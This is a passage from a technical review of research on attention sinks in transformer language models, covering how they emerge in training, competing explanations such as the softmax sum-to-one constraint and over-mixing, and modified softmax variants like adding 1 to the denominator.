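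Their evidence from a real model is weaker than the theory. In one head in layer 3 of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, two tokens of the prompt act as sinks for the tokens that follow. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the head's outputs to their main directions of variation, the tokens fell into groups according to which sink they attended to. Similar groups were still visible in layer 17. The grouping in layer 3 is almost guaranteed, since tokens that attend to the same sink receive the same value. The grouping in layer 17 is more informative because it shows that the difference survives 14 layers, but other heads could also have kept neighbouring tokens similar.

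To test whether the tags matter, Zhang and colleagues compressed Phi-3 Medium by setting half of its weights to zero in three ways. One method, OATS, also keeps a low-rank part of each matrix, a compact summary of its main directions, and this preserved the sinks. In one head, removing the low-rank part from the query, key and value matrices removed the sinks. The models compressed with the other two methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, lost certain sinks in a late layer. All three models did about equally well on MMLU questions with no worked examples in the prompt. With up to five examples, the OATS model did better than the other two, and the SparseGPT model did not improve at all. Zhang and colleagues argue that tags help a model keep the examples apart. But the three methods change weights throughout the network, and other damage from those changes could also make a model worse at using examples.

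*Attention Sinks* reports that probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, can read information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. It also finds the mechanism in more heads of reasoning models. A [BOS] at the front can't carry information about the text, because its value is the same for every text, but a later sink can gather information from the words before it. Finding information with a probe doesn't show that later layers use it.

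The tags must also differ from one another to separate more than one group of tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token and the first period have almost identical normalised vectors, so a head passes on nearly the same value whichever one a token attends to. The secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues found in DeepSeek-14B and Qwen models have the same problem, because their vectors point in almost the same direction as the [BOS] vector. Such sinks could at most mark whether a token attends to any sink. The two sinks in the Phi-3 head must have different values, because the tokens formed separate groups. Catch, tag, release is therefore most plausible for later sinks that keep distinct vectors, and it is unknown how many of those a typical model has.

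## When do sinks appear during training, and what changes them?

In small language models, sinks appear early in training. The number of heads that develop one depends on the optimiser settings and the amount of data, and changing the start of the training sequences can move the sink to another token. Gu and colleagues found this by training many models and changing one part of the setup at a time. For larger models, researchers have mostly studied checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. These show the order of events in one run but not their causes.

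### The standard run

Gu and colleagues' standard model uses the LLaMA2 design, with 10 layers of 8 heads each and about 60 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back. They trained it on 5 billion tokens from the Pile, in sequences of 2,048 tokens, for 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each, or about four passes through the data.

Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then strengthened. At the end of training, 18.2% of heads had a sink on the first token, and the validation loss (the model's error on text it hadn't trained on) was 3.73. The sink rate was 45% in an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model from the same study and is 99% in LLaMA3-8B, so the percentages from the small models don't carry over to large ones.

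Gu and colleagues conclude that batch size, the feed-forward activation function and the number of heads per layer don't affect whether sinks form. Sink rates ranged from 16% to 18% across batches of 0.25 to 2 million tokens, from 14% to 18% across six activation functions, and from 11% to 20% across one to eight heads per layer. Small differences in sink rate between runs may not mean much.

### Learning rate and weight decay

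The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. With 20,000 steps, lowering it from 0.0008 to 0.0001 delayed the sinks and cut the final sink rate from 32.2% to 2.9%. But a model with a lower learning rate also learns less in the same number of steps, and its loss was higher (3.92 instead of 3.70). Gu and colleagues therefore also trained models for longer when the learning rate was lower, keeping the product of the two constant:

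| Learning rate | Steps | Sink rate (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.4 | 3.79 |
| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18.2 | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.8 | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.3 | 3.67 |

The sink rate still falls with the learning rate, but now the loss does too, so the model with the fewest sinks predicts text best. Gu and colleagues write that sinks emerge once a model is "trained effectively". That fits the timing of the sinks in the standard run, but the number of sinks doesn't measure how well a model has learned. The learning rate may not be the only cause of the trend in the table, because the longer runs also repeated the same 5 billion tokens more often, up to 16 times.

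Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, which discourages very large ones. It had a larger effect on the sinks:

| Weight decay | Sink rate (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2 | 3.72 |
| 0.1 (standard) | 18.2 | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.1 | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.7 | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.1 | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 0.01 | 5.24 |

Sinks form without any weight decay, so weight decay doesn't cause them. A weight decay of 0.5 more than doubles the sink rate and makes predictions slightly worse. At 5.0 the sinks disappear, but the model also predicts much worse, with a perplexity of about 189 (a loss of 5.24) compared with 42 for the standard model. The sinks probably disappear more because training failed than because weight decay affects them specifically.

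### Too little data

Gu and colleagues also trained models on smaller samples of the Pile, down to 50 million tokens, with the same batch size and number of steps. With less data, the sinks disappeared.

A model that sees 50 million tokens 400 times will start to memorise them, so overfitting, rather than the small amount of data, might explain why it doesn't form sinks. Gu and colleagues argue against this. With 50 or 100 million tokens, their models began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the sink rate stayed below 1% throughout. But sinks appear in the standard run during those same steps, so overfitting could still have prevented them. A model that starts to overfit well after step 2,000 would be a better test.

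### Moving the sink to another token

Developers usually join training documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length, so a sequence can start in the middle of a sentence. In some runs, Gu and colleagues replaced some of the first few tokens of every sequence with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. In others, they put the same token at the same early position in every sequence. The table gives sink rates in percent, with a dash where they report no figure.

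| Change to every training sequence | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | – | – |
| Random token at position 1 | 27.0 | – | – |
| Random token at position 2 | 21.0 | – | – |
| Random tokens at positions 1 and 2 | 2.0 | 14.1 | – |
| Fixed token at position 1 | 74.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed token at position 2 | 0 | 69.0 | 0 |
| Fixed token at position 3 | 0 | 0 | 69.6 |

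A random first token is a slightly better sink than a real one, which is further evidence that the token's meaning doesn't matter. When the first two tokens are both random, the sink moves to the second. The first token still attends only to itself in this case, so that property alone probably doesn't explain why the first token usually becomes the sink. With more random tokens, sinks tend to disappear.

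A fixed token is a sink in about four times as many heads as an ordinary first token, and when it is present, the first token is not a sink in any head. The fixed token's starting vector is the same in every sequence, so the model can presumably recognise it without working out which token came first.

Gu and colleagues also changed the loss. In ordinary training, the first token is the only one the model never has to predict, because nothing comes before it. They left a prefix of several tokens out of the loss and let every token attend to the whole prefix. With a five-token prefix, a sink still formed on just one token, but it could be any token in the prefix. That token also had the massive activations. The experiment changed both the loss and the causal mask, so it doesn't show which change moved the sink.

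Limiting how far back tokens can attend did not move the sink off the first token. For tokens late in the sequence, the oldest token they could still attend to typically did not become a sink.

### Fixed tokens further into the text

The fixed token in Gu and colleagues' experiments was never later than position 3. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, put a fixed mask token at various positions in the training sequences. When it was near the beginning, for instance at position 2, it became the sink instead of the first token. When it was at about position 16 or later, the first token was the sink.

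The causal mask may explain this. Tokens before the fixed one can't attend to it, so if they need a sink, their sink has to come before it too. A model that learns to use the first token for them could then use it for every later token. But in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, only 15 can't attend to a fixed token at position 16, which seems a weak incentive to use the first token instead. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

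Together, these experiments suggest that sinks depend on where [BOS] sits in the training sequences, not just on whether the tokenizer adds it. If every training sequence starts with [BOS], the model should develop strong sinks on it and may never need to learn to recognise an arbitrary first token. If Mistral-7B-v0.3's developers trained it this way, that would fit the finding that it loses almost all its sinks without [BOS].

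If developers add [BOS] before cutting the text into sequences, as Llama 2's did, the token ends up at different positions in different sequences, so training should favor both kinds of sink. Llama 2 forms sinks both on a [BOS] in the middle of a text and on an ordinary first word. Fu and colleagues' experiment doesn't match this case exactly, because their token stayed at the same position in every sequence.

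A model trained without [BOS] has to rely on position alone. The small models trained this way had fewer sinks, but Qwen2-7B, which also has no [BOS], has them in about 80% of its heads, so strong sinks don't require a fixed token.

### Why a sink keeps growing

Guo and colleagues studied why sinks strengthen during training, using their synthetic task with 64 characters. In this task, a head copies an earlier character after one of three triggers and attends to [BOS] after ordinary characters. Errors on both parts were close to zero within 1,000 steps, but the attention score from ordinary characters to [BOS] kept rising long afterwards, and [BOS]'s value vector kept shrinking.

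To explain this, Guo and colleagues analysed a simplified model. They assume that the feed-forward layer already predicts perfectly after ordinary characters and that only two things still change: the score $\alpha$ that an ordinary character gives [BOS], and [BOS]'s value vector $\beta$. All the other scores of ordinary characters are 0. After character $v$, in a text with $n$ characters besides [BOS], the model's output is

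$$\log p_v \;+\; \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+n}\,\beta \;+\; \frac{1}{e^{\alpha}+n}\,u$$

where $p_v$ holds the correct probabilities of the next character, and $u$ is the sum of the value vectors of all $n$ characters. The first term alone would give perfect predictions, so whatever the head adds can only make them worse. The exception is a vector with the same number in every coordinate, because the final softmax ignores a constant added to all scores.

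Suppose first that $\beta$ is such a harmless vector. Training can then reduce the error by raising $\alpha$, which shrinks the last term roughly in proportion to $e^{-\alpha}$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so both the loss and its slope are proportional to $e^{-2\alpha}$. This gives

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \propto e^{-2\alpha} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t$$

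The score never stops rising, but it rises more and more slowly. Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 1.15 to it.

Now suppose instead that $\alpha$ is large and fixed. Almost everything the head adds then comes from $\beta$, and training moves it towards

$$\beta^{*} = c\,\mathbf{1} - e^{-\alpha} u$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones and $c$ is a constant. The first part is harmless. For a large vocabulary of size $V$ and a random start, it is about $\sqrt{V}$ times shorter than the initial value vector, or 8 times shorter with 64 characters. The second part exactly cancels the last term of the output. So in this model the sink's value points away from the other tokens' values, which is the purpose that Cunningham and Muça Cirone proposed for the first token's value in Llama-3.1-8B.

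Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement. When the value of [BOS] is harmless, heads benefit from putting more attention on it, and that extra attention increases the pressure to make the value harmless. [BOS] takes this role because the causal mask lets every token attend to it.

The proofs are narrower than this account. Each of the first two results holds one variable fixed while the other changes. A third result shows that for any $\alpha$, even a small one, some $\beta$ gives the lowest possible loss. The theory therefore explains why a sink would grow once it has started to form, but it doesn't prove that training must end with one. In the experiments, the models did end up with large scores for [BOS].

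Experiments give more direct evidence that the softmax plays a role. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, the score for [BOS] did not rise and its value vector did not shrink. In three-layer models, they also compared optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. With Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, the length of [BOS]'s residual-stream vector grew steadily during training. With plain gradient descent, the vector stayed at an ordinary length but the sinks remained. Massive activations may therefore depend partly on the optimiser, at least in these small models.

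### Checkpoints of larger models

Guo and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in OLMo-7B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They followed layer 24 over about 449,000 steps, using the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." OLMo has no [BOS], and the sinks were the first word and the period.

Attention to these two tokens rose quickly at the start of training, then levelled off at 90–100% of the total. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the first token's score kept rising relative to other tokens' scores, while the sinks' value vectors became much shorter than those of other tokens. The length of the first token's residual-stream vector grew linearly, as in the three-layer models trained with Adam. In the finished model, 128 randomly chosen tokens at the end of the text all gave the sinks nearly the same score, as the theory predicts.

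This is consistent with mutual reinforcement but doesn't test it, because Guo and colleagues didn't change anything in OLMo's training, and two quantities that move together can also have a common cause. The evidence comes from one sentence and one layer, and Guo and colleagues consider the logarithmic growth of the score in OLMo inconclusive.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, followed a much larger model. It has 30 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for any one token, and its design and training settings are those of Qwen3. Its sinks changed position several times:

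| Stage of training | Where the sink was |
|---|---|
| Within the first 15 billion tokens | On the first token, starting in the middle layers |
| From about 230 billion to at least 460 billion tokens | Spread over the first several tokens, from layer 2 onwards |
| Later, for a short time | On the second token, from layer 2 onwards |
| Rest of training | On the first token, from the shallow layers onwards |

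Peng and colleagues attribute the return to the first token to the causal mask. They argue that the second token's vector mixes two tokens and so varies more between texts, which makes it harder to turn into a stable sink. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by intervening in training.

The table also shows a limit of studying small models. Gu and colleagues' standard run processed 20 billion tokens in total, which would cover only the first stage in Peng and colleagues' model. The small-model experiments show what makes a sink form or move early in training, but couldn't have detected a shift that takes hundreds of billions of tokens.

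Peng and colleagues also suggest that a model needs long training to build a first-token sink in its early layers without [BOS]. This would explain why removing [BOS] barely lowers the sink rate in recent Llama models, which were trained on far more text than older ones. But the generations also differ in design and data, and Mistral-7B-v0.3 doesn't fit the pattern.

They propose that developers could use the position of the sink to judge whether a model has finished pretraining, but caution that a later stage doesn't necessarily mean better performance. The evidence comes from only one training run, so it isn't clear whether other models go through the same stages in the same order.

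## Why would a transformer need somewhere to put spare attention?

The training experiments show when and where sinks form, but not what a model gains from them. The best-supported explanation is that the softmax makes every head distribute all of its attention weight at every token, although many heads have something to do at only a few. Some researchers argue instead that sinks keep the vectors of different tokens from blending in deep networks, or that they give the model a fixed point of reference.

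### The sum-to-one rule

The rule that a head's weights must add up to 1 is a widely discussed explanation for sinks, according to Su and colleagues.

How much a sink absorbs depends on the length of the text. Suppose it has a score of $s$ and the $n$ other tokens all score 0. The exponential of 0 is 1, so the sink's share of the attention is

$$p = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n}$$

Solving for the score gives

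$$s = \ln n + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Other tokens ($n$) | Sink's share with $s = 4$ | Score needed for a 95% share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 4.0 |
| 100 | 35% | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 14.5 |

A sink score high enough to make a head add almost nothing in a short sentence therefore has little effect in a long document. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the sink's value is zero and the ordinary values have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with one another. On a text of 1,000 tokens, a head with a sink score of 4 adds a vector of length 0.43, close to a plain average of the text's value vectors. If the sink had 95% of the attention, the length would be 0.02.

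The required score rises by 2.3 each time the text gets ten times longer. A model for long inputs has to learn sink scores that are high enough for its longest texts, or queries that match the sink better at later positions. Variation in the ordinary scores raises the required score further. If those scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the sink needs a score about 2 higher than if they were all equal to their mean. The sink rate falls with length, so some heads don't keep up, but those with the strongest sinks do.

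The rule that attention weights sum to one explains why the weight has to go somewhere, but not why it goes to one token. A head could spread the weight evenly, but then it would add the average of all the tokens' value vectors. It could also let each token attend to itself, which looks like a diagonal line on a heatmap. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) compares these diagonals with sinks as ways to switch a head off. With a diagonal, the head brings in nothing from other tokens, but it still adds a value computed from the token's own vector. It adds nothing only if the value matrix shrinks that vector to zero, and then no other token can read it through this head either. The value matrix can shrink [BOS] to zero without losing anything useful, because no other token needs its content.

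*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* proves how short the sink's value has to be. If a head gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its weight, its output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value is longer than $V_{\max}$, then

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

When all of a head's weight is on the sink, its output is exactly zero only if the sink's value is zero. If 95% of the weight is on the sink, the ordinary values have length at most 1, and the output has length at most 0.05, then the sink's value can't be longer than about 0.11. Mudarisov and colleagues measured median ratios of sink value length to ordinary value length from 0.05 to 0.30, so the sink's value is close to zero in only some of their models. At a ratio of 0.30, the same head would add a vector of length 0.24 or more, which is small but not close to zero.

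### Heads that act only after a trigger

Some heads only need to act at a few tokens. One head in Google's Gemma 7B, studied by Barbero and colleagues, acts at apostrophes and otherwise attends to [BOS]. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) turned this pattern into a small task and proved that a single-layer softmax model can solve it only with a sink.

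Each sequence in the task starts with [BOS] and has one trigger at a random position $j$. Three coordinates of each vector mark the token as [BOS], trigger or ordinary. The other coordinates, at least two, hold random numbers as the token's content, except in [BOS], where they are zero. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all the tokens since [BOS], including the trigger. Everywhere else it has to output zero:

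$$y^{(j)} = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)}, \qquad y^{(i)} = 0 \;\text{ for } i \neq j$$

For example, if one content coordinate is 0.4 in one ordinary token, −0.2 in another, and 0.7 in the trigger that follows, the output at the trigger should be 0.3 in that coordinate.

The theorem measures a model by its worst error over all possible inputs and positions. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every single-layer softmax model with a worst error of at most $\eta$ satisfies

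$$\alpha_{i,1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{at every non-trigger position } i$$

on a randomly drawn sequence with probability at least $1-\delta$. So as the error goes to zero, the weight on [BOS] at those positions goes to 1.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose models with ever smaller errors keep a fixed share of their attention on ordinary tokens at some non-trigger position. At least one ordinary token then gets substantial weight, even though the output there must be almost zero. Other tokens can't be counted on to cancel its contribution, because the same token can also appear near the start of a text, where there are few others and its weight is at least as large. Its contribution must therefore be tiny by itself, which means the value matrix shrinks the token's vector to almost nothing.

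But the head uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where it has to output the token's content. In the sequence [BOS], $z$, trigger, the target contains half of $z$. If $z$ and $z'$ are two shrunken tokens that differ in one content coordinate, the model gives almost the same output for both, but their targets differ by $\tfrac{1}{2}(z - z')$, so the error can't go to zero. [BOS] avoids this problem because its value never has to carry any content.

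This argument uses only the facts that softmax weights sum to at least some fixed positive amount and that adding a token to the text never raises an existing weight. Ran-Milo also constructs a head whose weights don't have to sum to one, and it solves the task with no attention on [BOS].

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The single-layer model has one head and no feed-forward layer, normalisation or residual stream. The target is exactly zero, every sequence contains a trigger, and [BOS] is always present and clearly marked. The theorem also gives no value for $\eta$, so we can't tell from it whether the errors that real models make are small enough to force a sink. A head in a language model can probably add a small unwanted vector at most tokens without much harm.

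The result for several layers is much weaker, guaranteeing only that at least one layer has a sink for at least one non-trigger token. That doesn't explain why most heads in Llama models have sinks, though a model with many trigger-like heads could well need many of them.

Ran-Milo's trained models, which used 16-token sequences, match the theorems. In a single-layer model, the non-trigger positions put nearly all their weight on [BOS], with almost no variation over 1,000 test sequences. In a four-layer model with four heads per layer, one head in the last layer gave [BOS] almost no attention, while other heads had strong sinks.

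### Over-mixing

Attention averages vectors, and repeated averaging makes them more alike. Researchers who study graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points, call this over-smoothing. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares it to mixing dollops of paint, which first form swirls and then a single colour. Lee notes that graph neural networks rarely have more than six layers, partly for this reason, and that attention doesn't prevent over-smoothing because the softmax never gives any token a weight of exactly zero.

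A simplified network illustrates how a sink could help. Suppose that each layer has one head, that values are the tokens' own vectors, and that the sink takes a share $s$ and adds nothing. The head spreads the rest of its attention evenly, so each token's vector changes as follows:

$$x_i \;\rightarrow\; x_i + (1-s)\,\bar{x}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average vector. The differences between tokens stay the same, but the part they have in common grows by a factor of $2-s$ in every layer. Without a sink, the common part doubles in each layer, so after 32 layers the differences are about 4 billion times smaller relative to it. With a sink share of $s = 0.95$, they are only about 5 times smaller.

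Real networks don't collapse like this. Feed-forward layers can create new differences between tokens, and most heads don't spread their attention evenly. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* cites a proof that single-head attention without a residual stream over-smooths with any mask, and that layer normalisation may prevent this. It is therefore uncertain how much protection real language models need.

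Barbero and colleagues argued in 2025 that sinks protect against too much mixing between tokens, which they call over-mixing. They tested this on Gemma 7B by changing one word in the prompt and measuring how much the other tokens' vectors changed. The change spread further when the prompt had no [BOS]. This is direct evidence that the sink limits mixing in a trained model. It doesn't show that sinks form for that purpose, because removing the sink raises all the other attention weights in any model that has learned to rely on one, whatever the reason it formed.

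Their other evidence comes from comparing models. Among the models they trained, those trained on longer sequences had more sinks, as over-mixing would predict. Within Llama 3.1, the share of heads with a sink rose with model size. *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (2026) reports their figure for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, as nearly 80%, where a head counts as having a sink if its average weight on [BOS] exceeds 0.8. Larger models are deeper, but they also have more heads and wider vectors, so the trend doesn't show that depth is the cause. Gu and colleagues found a clear increase with size in only one of the five families they compared.

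Sun, Canziani and colleagues found instead that the sink rate in their 7-billion-parameter models stayed about the same whatever the maximum sequence length, as long as training included short contexts. Only the model trained on predictions from position 1,024 onwards lost most of its sinks. If sinks mainly protected the model from mixing too many tokens, training on long contexts alone should have made them more common. The researchers conclude that sinks mostly help with predictions that depend on nearby words, by letting a head reduce the influence of distant tokens.

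The share formula suggests another explanation. With at least 1,000 other tokens, a sink needs a score of about 6 to reach a 30% share, but with ten it needs only about 1.5. Short contexts might therefore let a model start a sink at low scores and strengthen it from there. This would also explain why adding longer sequences to the training makes little difference, but nobody seems to have tested it.

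Graph transformers, which apply attention to networks of points such as the atoms in a molecule, are also at risk of over-smoothing. *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* finds that one such model, GRIT, rarely forms sinks on molecules, and forms even fewer when trained on larger graphs. Replacing only its scoring function with the dot product that language models use made sinks far more common, and control models with matched accuracy confirmed that the scoring function was the main cause. So the pressure to avoid over-smoothing and the sum-to-one rule aren't enough to produce a sink, because the head's scores must also be able to single out a token.

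*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) studies middle layers in which the tokens' vectors occupy few directions, which it measures by entropy. Across models, the change in the length of [BOS]'s vector has a correlation of −0.9 with entropy, and the vector's length has a correlation of 0.58 with the sink rate. The paper also proves that one extremely long vector is enough to lower the entropy, so low entropy is weak evidence that the ordinary tokens have become more alike. It is therefore also weak evidence against the over-mixing explanation, which predicts that tokens are less alike where sinks are strong. The 0.58 correlation accounts for about a third of the variation in sink rate and can't show which quantity causes the other.

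### A fixed reference point

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, propose that sinks work like the origin of a coordinate system. On this account, a model compares tokens by the angles between their vectors, and these angles are useful only if all tokens share an anchor. Attending to the same sink gives them one. The paper distinguishes three arrangements and links each to the way a model encodes position:

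| Arrangement | Models | Position encoding | Where the attention goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Mistral-7B-v0.1, Gemma-7B | Standard RoPE | 30–40% to the first token |
| Distributed | Qwen2.5, Phi-2 | RoPE with smaller rotations | 10–15% to each of several tokens |
| Bidirectional | BERT, XLM-RoBERTa | A learned vector for each position | To the first token in early layers, increasingly to the last token in deeper ones |

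In Llama-3.2-3B, 120 heads specialise in one token, always the first. Qwen2.5-7B has only seven such heads, and they mostly specialise in commas. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, has 77, all specialising in the markers at the start and end of the text.

The models do differ in these patterns, but they also differ in training data, tokenizer and size, so the link to position encoding is only a correlation. Gu and colleagues' small models with other position encodings and the rotation test in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* are both evidence against position encoding being the cause.

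The proposed mechanism also has a gap. Ruscio and colleagues trace the first token's advantage to its missing rotation, but with RoPE only the distance between two tokens affects their score:

$$(R_i\, q) \cdot (R_j\, k) = q \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k)$$

Numbering positions from 500 instead of 0 would rotate the first token but leave every attention score unchanged, so the first token's lack of rotation can't by itself give it an advantage.

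The other evidence describes the shape of attention in trained models. Ruscio and colleagues treated attention maps as networks, counted their clusters and loops, and found that Llama's maps look like stars with the first token at the centre. Any model with a first-token sink would produce such a star, whatever the sink is for. The texts were also only 6 to 50 tokens long, so the causal mask inflates the first token's share of attention in the GPT-style models.

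One measurement seems closer to testing the anchor idea. The average cosine similarity between the reference token's value and the change in the other tokens' vectors is 0.97 in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B, and about 0.5 in the middle and last layers. But a token that gives most of its weight to a sink receives mostly the sink's value, so its vector will tend to move in that direction even if no later layer uses the sink as an anchor. Ruscio and colleagues also removed the sinks from the attention weights and measured how the distributions changed, but this doesn't show how the model's predictions would change without a shared anchor.

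They describe these arrangements as optimal solutions and, from checkpoints of Pythia models, find that they appear in the earliest stages of training, before performance settles. Early appearance is compatible with all the explanations here. Showing that the arrangements are optimal would require a comparison with otherwise similar models that lack an anchor.

### Which experiments would separate them?

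Several of these explanations can be true together. The sum-to-one rule is a constraint, and the trigger task is a case where that constraint forces a head to use a sink. An inactive head also mixes less, so sinks that form for triggers will reduce mixing too. A correlation between strong sinks and little mixing therefore can't show whether sinks form to handle triggers or to limit mixing.

Depth is a better test, because over-mixing builds up over many layers and a one-layer model shouldn't need protection from it. Ran-Milo's single-layer models formed sinks anyway, and so did Guo and colleagues' model with one layer and one head. Over-mixing therefore isn't necessary for a sink, though it may still make sinks more common in deep models. Researchers could check this by training models that differ only in depth on a task with a fixed number of triggers. If over-mixing matters, the deeper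 models should put more weight on the sink than the task requires.

If a head uses a sink because it has nothing to add, its weight on the sink should drop at the tokens where it does add something. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B and the Llama 2 head that becomes active on code both do this. A need for less mixing overall doesn't predict which tokens a head should respond to, and a diagonal pattern, in which each token attends to itself, would meet that need as well as a sink. A diagonal pattern fails in the trigger task because the head must add nothing at most tokens and still be able to read their content later.

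The reference-point account, by contrast, predicts that the sink's value matters. Ruscio and colleagues describe the anchor as acting through the value each token receives, so a sink with a value of zero shouldn't work as one. Yet Gu and colleagues' small models did just as well with a sink whose value was fixed at zero, which is strong evidence that small models don't need an anchor of that kind. Large models might still use one, because the sink's value does matter in Llama-3.1-8B.

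Some disagreements in the literature are about how sinks form rather than what they are for. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* argues that sinks result from massive activations rather than from the softmax. These activations make the first token's vector nearly the same in every text. The paper finds that sinks consistently appear after the layer where massive activations begin. The account of keys in pre-norm models predicts this order, but the order doesn't rule out the softmax as the reason training favours sinks. Sinks can also form without massive activations.

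*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) identifies the components that produce the sink in GPT-2 and finds that architectures lacking any single one of them still form sinks. Different models may therefore build sinks in different ways, which is a reason to ask how a model builds a sink separately from why it needs one. These differences are easier to explain if the pressure to form a sink comes from something the models share, such as the softmax.

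## What happens when heads are allowed to attend to nothing?

If heads use sinks because the softmax makes them distribute all of their attention, heads with another way to add nothing should stop using sinks. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by changing the attention formula and training new models. In most of these models the first token gets little attention, and the models predict text about as well as ordinary ones. The effect on massive activations is less consistent, and it is unclear why some of the changed models do slightly better.

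### Adding 1 to the denominator

Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, argued that the softmax has a bug, because a head with nothing to add should be able to stay silent. His fix adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_1(s)_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{1 + \sum_l \exp(s_l)}$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator is the same as adding an imaginary token whose score is always 0 and whose value is zero, because the exponential of 0 is 1. The ratio between any two weights stays the same, but the weights no longer have to sum to 1. In the made-up head on "[BOS] The cat sat", the exponentials of the scores for "sat" add up to 50, so the extra 1 lowers each weight by only 2%. If all four scores were 10 lower, the ordinary softmax weights would not change, but the weights in Miller's version would add up to about 0.002.

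Miller wanted to make models easier to compress. Quantisation compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, but a few huge values stretch the scale so much that the ordinary values lose most of their precision. His post contains no experiments.

*From Attention to Activation* tested the formula by training two GPT-2 models that differed only in the softmax. The first token got 46% of all attention with the ordinary softmax and 4% with Miller's version. The change did not affect training stability or performance.

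The large activations remained, though. The paper measures them by kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and much higher when a few values are extreme. It attributes them to optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight. Kurtosis was 140 in models trained with Adam and about 3 in models trained with plain gradient descent, which is consistent with what Guo and colleagues saw in their three-layer models. The paper's best-known result, a fall in kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1, therefore needed a new optimiser as well as the new softmax. This optimiser, OrthoAdam, keeps its running averages of the gradients in rotated coordinates. Su and colleagues at one point credit the fall to the softmax alone.

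With both changes, using a basic method to store a 350-million-parameter model at 4 bits per weight raised its perplexity only from 16.3 to 17.1. The same method raised the perplexity of OpenAI's GPT2-Medium, which is the same size, from 28.8 to 2,435.

### An earlier test with a different result

Xiao and colleagues had already tried Miller's formula in the paper that introduced the window experiment. They trained three models with 160 million parameters each. One used the ordinary softmax, one used Miller's version, and one had a learned placeholder token at the front of every training sample. They then measured perplexity on a book with a cache of 1,024 tokens:

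| Model | Recent tokens only | First token kept | First two kept | First four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.9 | 18.5 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 1 added to the denominator | 29,214 | 19.9 | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

The model with Miller's softmax did far worse than the ordinary model when the first tokens left the cache. Although its heads could attend to nothing, it evidently still relied on those tokens. This seems to conflict with the drop from 46% to 4%, but the two studies measured different things. A few heads with strong sinks might be enough to make a model fail while barely raising the average attention on the first token.

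The formula may also be harder to use than it looks. Because the imaginary token's score is fixed at 0, a head can stay silent only by pushing the scores of all the real tokens far below 0. With 1,000 equally scored real tokens, each score would have to be about −9.9 for the imaginary token to get 95% of the weight. Raising the first token's score has the same result, and the model might learn to do that first. Neither study tested this.

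As Xiao and colleagues had hoped, the model with the learned token needed to keep only that token, whereas the ordinary model needed two. Without the learned token, its perplexity rose to 1,235, so it depended on its sink more than the ordinary model did.

### Extra keys and values

A head can also have a sink that isn't a token at all. Gu and colleagues gave each head a learned key $k^*$ and a value $v^*$, so that the output for token $i$ becomes

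$$o_i = \alpha_{i*}\, v^* + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{i*} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k^*/\sqrt{d_k})}{\exp(q_i \cdot k^*/\sqrt{d_k}) + \sum_l \exp(s_{il})}$$

The weights still sum to 1, but the sum now includes $\alpha_{i*}$. They compared several versions of this in their models with 60 million parameters:

| Addition | Sink rate on the addition (%) | Sink rate on the first token (%) | Validation loss | Massive activations |
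|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2 | 3.73 | Yes |
| Learned token at the front | 74.1 | 0 | 3.72 | Yes, on the added token |
| Extra key and learned value | 72.8 | 0.04 | 3.72 | No |
| Extra key, value fixed at zero | 73.3 | 0 | 3.72 | No |
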